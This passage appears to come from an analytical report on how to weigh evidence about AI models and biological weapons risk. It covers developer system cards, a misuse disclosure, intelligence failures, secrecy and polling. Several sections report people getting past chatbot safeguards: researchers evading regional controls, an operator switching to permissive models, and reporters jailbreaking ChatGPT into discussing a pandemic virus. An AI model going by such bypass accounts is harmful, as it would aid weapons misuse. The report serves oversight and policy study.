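| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Judged to have CB-1 capabilities; below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" | Same biological safeguards as Fable 5 |

In June, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had passed CB-1, and that it would therefore "treat" Mythos 5 as having done so. It used the same verb for Opus 5 in July. But in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic "judged" that the model had the capability. Read literally, the new wording presents a precaution as a finding, though it may only be looser drafting. The change matters to anyone who quotes the September card as proof that a model can help beginners make weapons, because Anthropic was more careful three months earlier.

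### Significant help below the threshold

Anthropic said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Both statements can be true because that threshold, CB-2, is about whether a model can replace a world-class specialist. If a team already has the specialist and the model raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%, the model has doubled the danger from that team without replacing the specialist.

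According to the June card, Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes to substitute for most top experts. Anthropic thought it might substitute for them in a few areas, and would probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances. The company therefore restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

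That was a sensible decision, but it shows that the threshold now matters less than its name suggests. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. In the June card, the company adds that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place.

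This change gives outsiders less to check, since they can argue about whether a model meets a written definition more easily than about whether the overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic called the remaining risk of a catastrophe from new weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model". It didn't say whether "low" meant one in 100 or one in 100,000 a year, so nobody can compare its judgement with the 0.3% that forecasters gave for human-caused epidemics.

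Anthropic used stronger language when it addressed a wider audience. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which it explained as capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else". The exercises described in June do not establish this, because they compared the model with the internet or with an estimate of how long the work would otherwise take, and a well-resourced group could also hire an expert.

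### The September 2026 misuse disclosure

Tests can show what a model might do for an attacker. Developers also have evidence from their customers' requests, which only they can see. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

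Two of the cases involved work that could make viruses more dangerous: a grant application about a mosquito-borne virus and a research plan on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In the last two, researchers used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

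Some news reports overstated Anthropic's findings. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. KEYT, an American broadcaster, described all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science.

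The cases are weak evidence of intent. Anthropic points out that the scientists evaded its controls, but it doesn't offer Claude in their regions, so anyone there had to evade them to use Claude for any purpose. Other details are more suspicious. The mosquito-borne virus research was to take place at a military institute, and one toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in official progress reports.

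An invented example shows how strongly such secrecy should count as evidence. Suppose one in 100 state-backed biology projects serves a weapons programme. All the weapons projects hide their purpose, but so do 20% of the innocent ones, perhaps to protect unpublished results. Out of 10,000 projects, 100 weapons projects and 1,980 innocent ones would be secretive. Learning that a project is secretive would raise the chance that it serves a weapons programme from 1% to about 5%. That justifies an investigation, but an innocent explanation would still be far more likely.

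Anthropic argues that capable actors make dangerous work look legitimate, and that even the scientists doing it may not know its real purpose. It cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where thousands of people believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The history is relevant, but the argument needs careful handling, because if innocent appearances count as a sign of a sophisticated weapons programme, ordinary scientists have no way to show that their work is legitimate.

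The cases also provide little evidence of how much Claude helped. In the bird flu case, classifiers blocked the high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest ones. The company estimated that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That must have saved the scientist much writing, but nobody knows what the scientist would have produced without Claude, or whether the application led to any laboratory work. None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, so they don't test the claim that Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-resourced group.

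The disclosure is most informative about detection. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the original request about the mosquito-borne virus, but the operator of the platform that normally carried such requests returned within days of being banned. The operator then used other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. One developer's safeguards can therefore push a determined user elsewhere without stopping the work. The classifiers blocked little of the toxin research because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge specialists' work on new compounds.

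The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic reported itself. A setting used in error disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had one of its own models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The number of flagged transcripts does not show how many the model missed, so this finding is reassuring only if the model flagged the right ones.

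Anthropic took the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses. It did not take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. The published details support Anthropic's conclusion better than they support the headlines, although readers have to trust the company's account of who the researchers were.

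### Why alarm and reassurance can both pay

A developer has reasons to exaggerate the danger of its models. A model that could help build a weapon must be powerful, which may impress customers and investors. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the misuse report. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Fear of misuse can also win support for rules that suit a developer. Anthropic, which was already running a programme for trusted users, concluded from the misuse cases that advanced biological capabilities are safe only in such programmes.

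The same company also has reasons to play down the danger, because an unfavourable finding can delay a release. In its August post, Anthropic said it had blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 so that customers could use the model for other things while the company refined the classifier. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Both parts of Anthropic's position, that the model was powerful enough to be dangerous and that it was safe enough to sell with safeguards, suited its commercial interests.

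These motives show which statements need the most checking, not that the findings are wrong. A claim deserves more trust when making it harms the company's interests. Blocking biology requests frustrated paying customers, and reporting the filter lapse was embarrassing. Anthropic also admitted in June that a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Claiming that Fable 5 offers help available nowhere else did the company much less harm, as did judging the remaining risk to be low.

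### The company heads' open letter

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory, extend it to the machines that make DNA, and require sellers to keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and signatories.

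Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in Fortune that the chief executives wanted protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. The law they requested would also place the new duties on another industry, which is convenient for AI companies because effective screening would reduce the pressure to restrict their models.

Self-interest can't explain the whole list of signatories. It includes Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Drew Endy, who thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect. Executives of DNA companies also signed, although companies that already screen orders would benefit from a law requiring their competitors to do so.

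The signatories could agree because the letter claims little about AI. It calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and says that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. It then warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode. Three weeks later, US senator Ossoff (2026) quoted that warning in a letter to the White House science office. Without its original context, the warning sounds more like an expert finding. The original letter is good evidence of broad support for screening but adds almost nothing to what is known about the size of the risk from AI.

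The White House responded to the same concern in November with a policy on DNA orders. The Congressional Research Service explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy DNA from certified suppliers. This falls short of the letter's request, because buyers without federal money have no such duty. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

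### Outside checks

Developers know things about their models that nobody else can learn without their cooperation. They can test versions that do not refuse requests, compare a model at different stages of training and read customers' conversations. Ignoring their findings because they have a financial interest would mean discarding some of the best evidence available.

Several outside checks exist, but each covers only part of what a developer claims:

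- **Invited testers.** Anthropic ran most of its tests itself but also used outside experts, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. The panel found Mythos 5 more capable overall than its predecessor. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which both the June and September cards mention, concerned AI research and not biology.
- **Independent benchmarks.** SecureBio and others can compare companies' models using the same questions, though only to measure what the models know.
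- **Attempts to break safeguards.** OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards with a single general method. This tests the safeguards, not whether the model behind them is dangerous.
- **Governments.** Some officials test models using secret material, and others can restrict a release.

Government responses to risks from released models have so far involved much improvisation. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how, after Fable 5's release, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions.

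SecureBio also complains that access for outside testers varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that nothing obliges a company to act on what they find. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the problems. SecureBio does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in seeing it required, but its description of the gaps fits Anthropic's account of its own process.

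Little law governs how AI developers judge their own models. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that companies' safety policies were voluntary in the United States. By September 2026, Anthropic had a separate framework for complying with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has still not created broad federal powers over AI. Anthropic has proposed that developers should have to test their models, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

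An outside audit could check the misuse cases without a new law. Anthropic could let a few independent biologists who own no shares in the company read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own estimate of how much Claude had helped. They would not need to name the scientists or countries involved.

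## Judging a risk whose details are secret

Anthropic left the scientists' names out of its misuse report, and Righetti kept back some of his reasoning about the viruses an attacker might choose. Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons has gaps like these. A gap can hide strong evidence, weak evidence or none at all, so readers have to decide how far to believe claims they cannot check. Knowing why the details are missing helps them decide.

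### Four reasons for withholding

Governments classify much of what they know about groups and states that might want biological weapons. Publishing it could expose an informant or alert a group that someone is reading its messages. This intelligence is mainly evidence about whether anyone is trying to build a weapon.

Researchers who test AI models worry instead that their results may be an information hazard. A paper listing the dangerous questions that a model answered correctly would tell an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept some questions out of open debate for a similar reason. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND developed for its own research. Staff rate how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, and the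 two ratings together put the work into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can be published in full. Riskier work may go ahead if the researchers leave out sensitive methods or data, and in rare cases a project has to stop. An independent body oversees these judgements, although the procedure still relies heavily on researchers regulating themselves.

Export-control law can prevent testers from sharing results even with each other. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that two sets of American rules apply. The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls information about military weapons. Under both sets, giving controlled information to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people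 work in the same office in San Francisco.

An American who emails a British colleague about a model's answers may therefore need a licence. Getting one can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. The Commerce rules let companies share certain biological information with citizens of 43 countries, mostly Western allies, without a licence, but the State Department's rules have no such exception for biological agents. Both sets of rules exempt published information, but this rarely helps because most test results are confidential. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing.

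Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, such as protecting a product or avoiding embarrassment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, nobody outside a company can validate its internal red-teaming, because developers do not release their evaluations in a form others could repeat.

Details of a single case can be kept secret for more than one reason. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot for its maker before release and found its answers about a possible attack chilling, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen, in case the article inspired someone, and he declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Withholding the pathogen's name protects the public, but withholding the chatbot's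 name mainly protects the company. Relman considered the safeguards that the company added after his tests insufficient, and others can't check them without knowing which chatbot he tested.

| Reason | What outsiders cannot see | Who could release it | What could usually be published anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified intelligence | Who is trying to build a weapon, and how officials know | Governments | How many independent sources there are, and whether anyone disagrees |
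| Information hazard | Test questions, answers and methods | Researchers and their employers | The number of people tested, the comparison and the scores |
| Export-control law | Controlled details that foreign experts would need to see | The company, with a government licence | Whether the law delayed a test or excluded an expert |
| Commercial secrecy | Customers' conversations, training details and contract terms | Companies | Which model failed, and what the company did about it |

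The last column is a judgement about what would be safe in most cases. It suggests that a good reason for hiding one detail rarely justifies hiding everything related to it.

### Who knows what

Governments and companies each have evidence that the other lacks, according to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). Companies understand their models and can see suspicious behaviour by users, but they lack classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups. Governments have that intelligence but know much less about the models and almost nothing about who uses them and what those users ask.

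In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency learns that a small group wants to make a toxin and is stuck on one step. An AI company notices a customer asking repeatedly about that step and assumes the customer is a student. Either would investigate if it knew what the other knew, but without that information both could miss the threat.

The companies' comments on the alleged plot in India suggest that such gaps exist. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the accused doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI's spokesperson, relying on public reports, said the information he sought was already online. Google's spokesperson said the company did not know enough to comment. Eight months after the arrest, neither company gave a public account based on the conversations.

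This division of knowledge should affect how people treat expert testimony. An official with access to secret files may know a great deal about a group's intentions but not whether a chatbot would help it, while a company's tester may know what the chatbot can do but not whether anyone dangerous is using it. Each is an authority on one part of the problem, but listeners tend to treat them as authorities on all of it.

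Hersman and Nelson believe the lack of intelligence has also distorted testing. In their view, companies worry too much about a lone terrorist with a virus and too little about states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, takes nearly the opposite position and wants government testers to concentrate on pandemics, because nobody can test for every harmful capability and a long list of tests would divert attention to lesser dangers.

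Hopkins has the stronger case on the size of the possible harm, but smaller attacks are more likely, which supports Hersman and Nelson. Settling the argument would require knowing how often real groups pursue each kind of weapon, and governments keep that secret. Hersman and Nelson are less convincing when they suggest that companies have backtracked on safety commitments partly because the companies lack classified data. They offer no evidence for this, and commercial pressure is at least as good an explanation.

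### Government testing

Government testing bodies are the main attempt to join the two halves. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute, which also tests models for American companies. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to work with security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain national security tests.

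Such a test could use classified knowledge without revealing it to the company. An agency that knows where past weapons programmes got stuck can write questions about those steps. Officials with security clearance put the questions to the model, compare the answers with what the agency knows, and tell the company only whether the model passed. But a company told only that its model failed has little idea what to fix. Hersman and Nelson therefore want staff in both government and the companies to have clearance, so they can examine the intelligence and the companies' data together.

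In the United States this system is voluntary. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) told Congress that companies can report their safety results to CAISI but that no federal law requires it. She was encouraged that CAISI was testing LLMs for biological uplift, but noted that biological design tools had not received the same attention. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that CAISI test those tools too, with help from TRAINS, a taskforce of several government agencies. It also warned that the administration had proposed cutting CAISI's budget.

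Judging this risk requires people who understand biology, AI and intelligence, and few people do. The New York Times reported that several leading biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, and that nobody had replaced them by April 2026. A White House official said that staff at the council and several agencies were still working on biodefence.

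The public knows more about how these arrangements work than about what government testers have found. When Pannu described the biological abilities of LLMs to Congress, she cited public benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but no results from CAISI. Developers' system cards give scores, the size of some exercises and their conclusions, but generally leave out the hazardous questions and the full answers, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Results that draw on classified intelligence would normally be classified too.

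But classification does not explain every gap. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers cover unclassified evaluations, according to Hopkins. If CAISI does not publish a result from one of these evaluations, the reason is more likely to be an information hazard or a company's commercial interests. An official who declines to give a result could at least say which reason applies.

### The White House briefing

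Some of the best-known evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from demonstrations that the public cannot check. In April 2023 (the date given in Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*), Rocco Casagrande carried a small black box into a government building beside the White House. Casagrande is a former United Nations weapons inspector and was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a contractor that took part in several early studies of LLMs. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

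The New York Times gives a different account, in which Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and a colleague took the box to the meeting. The accounts may describe a joint effort. They differ on who questioned the chatbot, but in both it was a trained scientist.

The tubes showed that someone could obtain the unassembled ingredients. But the demonstration, like that year's classroom exercise with chatbots, included no comparison with people working without AI. Publishing the recipe would not provide that comparison, and even the officials in the room could not have obtained it by examining the box.

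Casagrande was more careful in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, a summary of "what can be shared publicly" that he submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023. At Anthropic's request, his team had written several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. They asked the models each question at least ten times, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

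"At least sometimes" is a weak standard, because a model that answers correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A beginner may not recognise which answer is correct. The comparison with older versions of the models was more informative. The team put more than a dozen questions to them, 10,000 times, and found them significantly less able to answer. That was good evidence of rapid progress, and Casagrande correctly expected later models to make fewer mistakes.

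He also acknowledged that the red-teaming did not show whether the models' knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether an LLM was a better source than a search engine or a library. Nobody had yet run a large enough comparison, which he called "a major shortcoming of our work so far", but this admission has received much less attention than the box of test tubes.

His statement also shows the danger of relying on an early summary. He told the senators that, in a preliminary study by RAND and Gryphon, teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but not the scientific side. The RAND results published the following year, apparently from the same study, showed no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both statements could be true if the gain in operational planning was too small to affect the overall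 scores. But someone who had heard only the summary would have been more worried than someone who read the published study.

### The chatbot transcripts

In April 2026 The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave scientists information about biological weapons. The newspaper left out the most sensitive details and showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Having outside experts review the transcripts is better than asking readers to trust the scientists who held the conversations.

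Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the chatbots' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the practical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The article does not say how many of the seven considered the conversations dangerous or whether any of them thought a beginner could use the advice.

The companies disputed the danger. Google said that its experts had found the information in Esvelt's conversations public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI denied that one of the examples meaningfully increased anyone's ability to cause harm. All three companies have an interest in disputing the danger. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI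 over copyright.

Readers also can't tell how typical the conversations were. Esvelt has probed chatbots for years, sometimes pretending to be a novelist or an ethicist, and shared the results that worried him. If the chatbots refused 95 of 100 requests and he shared the other five responses, those five would show that the safeguards can fail but not how often. A count of all the attempts would have given readers much more information without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

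The Times made one check of its own, in which its reporters used a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT. The chatbot then discussed details of the virus featured in the White House demonstration almost three years earlier. The test supports the claim that determined users could still get past the safeguards. It does not settle how much those users would gain, which was the main subject of the companies' replies.

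A better test would keep the dangerous material secret but publish reviewers' ratings of it. The reviewers could receive a mixture of chatbot answers and material that a person had found online in the same amount of time, without knowing which was which. If they rated the chatbot answers as no more useful than the online material, the companies would have a strong defence.

### Iraq and the cost of a confident warning

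Secret evidence about biological weapons has been wrong before, with damaging results. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the mistake in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces the biological judgement largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the Americans, but would not give them direct access to him. American officials turned his claims into almost 100 reports.

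Three other people had supplied one report each about mobile facilities. One later took back his claims. American officials had already declared another a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report, and it went into the estimate. The estimate attributed the judgement to "multiple sensitive sources", which was true but obscured how much depended on Curveball. It also called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

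The analysts had also stopped counting contrary evidence against their view. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the mobile units used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When searches found no mobile units, a CIA memorandum presented this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. But if finding a weapon would raise the probability that a programme exists, failing to find one must lower it, at least a little, so analysts cannot count both results as confirmation.

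Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq later declared more than 30,000. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, and the commission found that this earlier error influenced their later overestimate. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. He held up a vial of powder and said that this amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Like the tubes in Casagrande's box, the vial made a danger easy to picture. Nobody doubted that a small amount of some agents could kill many people, but the vial added no evidence that Iraq had any, which was the claim in dispute.

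Powell's security clearance gave him access to secret intelligence, and he had tried to remove doubtful claims from his speech. But nobody told him that CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then.

### The Soviet programme and the cost of caution

In the Soviet case, by contrast, Western intelligence underestimated the weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet weapons institutes, defected in October 1989, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2019). Wright (2001), in the Guardian obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research. Pasechnik described a network of laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, that employed several thousand scientists and technicians. A second senior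 defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992.

A treaty-breaking programme of that size had therefore run for more than 14 years before Western governments grasped its extent. They had noticed some signs of it. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an outbreak in 1979, probably of anthrax, resulted from an accident at a Soviet military facility. But in a declassified CIA assessment, analysts wrote cautiously about the wider programme, saying that limited testing of new agents "may have occurred as early as 1981" and that the effect on Soviet plans for using such weapons was unknown. A reader could have believed all of this without realising that the programme employed thousands of people.

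Outsiders still can't tell how much of the underestimate came from missing information and how much from caution. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes historians who learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from official records. An unknown number of American reports on the subject remain classified.

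The same historians describe a secret American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a hidden biological weapons programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons. A false claim about a secret programme can do harm even if the public never hears it, because the other side may respond by building weapons of its own.

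Neither trust in officials nor suspicion of them works as a general rule. Distrusting every official claim would have been right about Iraq, but treating the lack of a loud official warning as reassurance would have been a mistake about the Soviet Union. An outsider therefore has to ask how likely officials would be to say the same thing if they were wrong.

### How far a warning should move an outsider

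Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile group is using AI to develop a biological weapon. A senior official then announces that secret evidence points to such a group. If the group exists, officials would give this warning 80% of the time. The outsider's new estimate should depend on how often officials would give the same warning if there were no such group.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the danger is real in 100, and officials warn in 80 of those. In the other 900 there is no such group. If officials still warn in 40% of those 900, they give 360 false warnings, so only 80 of the 440 warnings are correct, or 18%. If they warn in only 10%, they give 90 false warnings, and 80 of the 170 warnings are correct, or 47%.

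The general formula is:

chance of danger after a warning = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance, before the warning, that the danger is real. If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is *t*, and if it is not, the chance is *f*. In the table, *t* is always 80%.

| Chance before the warning | After it, if officials would warn 40% of the time anyway | After it, if they would warn only 10% of the time |
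|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |

Reasonable people can hear the same warning and disagree widely about the risk because they started with different estimates of it or trust officials to different degrees.

Some facts about the office and its warning help to estimate *f*. It should be higher if the office has given many similar warnings and few have been confirmed. It should also be higher if officials expect more blame for missing an attack than for a false alarm, or if a warning would bring them money or support for a policy they already wanted. It should be lower if the official gives details that others could later prove wrong, or if the warning embarrasses the government that issues it.

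Some false warnings are honest mistakes. The analysts who relied on Curveball believed him, so checking their sincerity would not have revealed the problem. An outsider needs to know how the officials tested their evidence, as well as whether they seem truthful.

Repeated warnings are weaker evidence than they seem if they share a source. With the less selective officials, who would warn 40% of the time anyway, a second warning based on separate evidence would raise the probability from 18% to 31%. If the second official has only read the first one's report, the probability should stay at 18%. The same applies to the almost 100 reports from Curveball, since they all came from one witness.

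The formula also applies when officials give no warning. If they would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, their silence lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 4%. But officials may be poorly informed, as they were about the Soviet programme. If they would warn only 20% of the time when the danger is real and 10% when it is not, their silence lowers the probability only to 9%.

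A 47% chance that such a group exists is not a 47% chance of a successful attack, but 18% may be enough to justify an inexpensive precaution.

### What secrecy protects

Critics sometimes underrate the case for secrecy. Informants will not talk to a government that cannot protect them. Publishing a model's most dangerous answers would help people who want to cause harm, even if it embarrassed the company into improving its safeguards. Esvelt, who wants more public scrutiny of AI companies, considered some of his own transcripts too dangerous to share with The New York Times.

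Commercial confidentiality can also serve the public. Relman saw a model before its release, and the company added safeguards afterwards. It might not have shown him the model if he had been free to publish his findings. Even export controls can encourage testing. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a company may be legally responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, so it has a reason to test for this before release.

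These arguments justify withholding recipes, test questions, informants' identities and ways around safeguards, but not how many people took part in a test, whether there was a comparison group, or whether some of the experts disagreed with the conclusion. Most of the useful remedies involve publishing this second kind of information.

### Four remedies

One remedy is an independent panel whose members have security clearance. The Silberman-Robb commission shows that this can work. It saw every document that the agencies had used to reach their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and it and its staff interviewed hundreds of officials. The unclassified version of its report ran to more than 600 pages, according to the Arms Control Association, although the sections on Iran and North Korea remained secret. The public chapter on Iraq also marks a place where the classified version contains more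 about a source, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

But the commission reported two years after the invasion. A panel on AI and biological weapons would be more useful if it met regularly and could examine a claim before a government acted on it. It would need access to companies' records as well as secret intelligence, or it would lack the same information as everyone else. It should also include people who doubt the prevailing view, since a panel chosen entirely by the officials it reviews may share their assumptions.

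Export-control law would make such a panel harder to assemble, because many leading biosecurity experts are not American. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exemption for approved organisations that test models, with conditions such as personnel screening, record-keeping and audits. That seems a sensible trade, since the controls and the tests are both meant to prevent weapons development.

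Recording dissent is an easier remedy. In December 2002 a CIA officer argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, while a weapons analyst insisted that his information was reliable. One sentence in the official estimate could have told policymakers, without identifying Curveball, that the judgement depended mainly on one man whom American officials had been unable to question and whom some of them distrusted.

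Dissent helps only if readers act on it. The same estimate attributed its nuclear judgement to "most agencies" and gave it only "moderate confidence", but the judgement still became a central part of the case for war. Reports on AI models could make disagreement harder to ignore by giving the number of reviewers on each side and the main reason for the split. For example, a report could say, without revealing anything dangerous, that five of seven reviewers thought the model could help a trained biologist and one thought it could help a beginner.

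Testers can also publish their methods while keeping the hazardous items secret. Casagrande's statement partly does this by describing what his questions covered and how often his team asked them, but it gives no scores. A fuller account would include the share of correct answers for each stage of the work, the refusal rate and the result for people using only the internet. A second team with approved access could then run the same questions and report whether its results matched. This would answer much of the Federation of American Scientists' complaint without putting the questions online.

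The fourth remedy is to fix the test in advance, as Active Site did for the main outcome of its laboratory trial. Before seeing the model's answers, a government body running a secret test could publish the number of questions, the comparison group and the score that would count as dangerous. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code computed from their text that would change if anyone altered a word. Auditors could later use the code to confirm that the questions had stayed the same, without revealing them to the public.

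Setting the test in advance stops officials and companies from moving the threshold once they know the result, but it does not make a badly chosen threshold sensible or end arguments over wording. The National Academies named their triggers in advance, yet people could still disagree over the word "predictably" after the phage study. A numerical pass mark, such as a minimum share of designs that must work, would have made that disagreement less likely.

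## What public opinion can and cannot show

Anyone who sets the pass mark for a test of dangerous capabilities must decide how much risk is too much. Expertise in virology and access to classified information don't settle that question, and in a democracy the public has a claim to be heard on it. Polling firms have asked many people about AI, and a few of their questions mention biological weapons, usually alongside several other dangers.

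### What people say about AI and weapons

In September 2025 the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 American adults online whether AI could be put to dangerous use in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

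Someone who worried only about blackmail would have said yes to this question, and so would someone who thought an AI-designed weapon was barely possible. The share who had biological weapons in mind could be anywhere from almost none to the full 63%.

Respondents to the poll also chose between saying that people harmed by faulty AI advice should be able to sue and saying that Congress should protect companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". They preferred the first option by 59% to 20%. Few people will choose an option with that example attached, and the result might have been closer without it.

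The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. One question described government testing of AI models for dangers that included cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, then gave an argument for the tests and an argument against. Of the respondents, 59% favoured testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

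Other questions offered a choice between two policies, with no arguments against either. "Guardrails" meant compulsory safety measures, including measures to stop people using AI to create bioweapons. "No regulation" made users solely responsible for illegal activity.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
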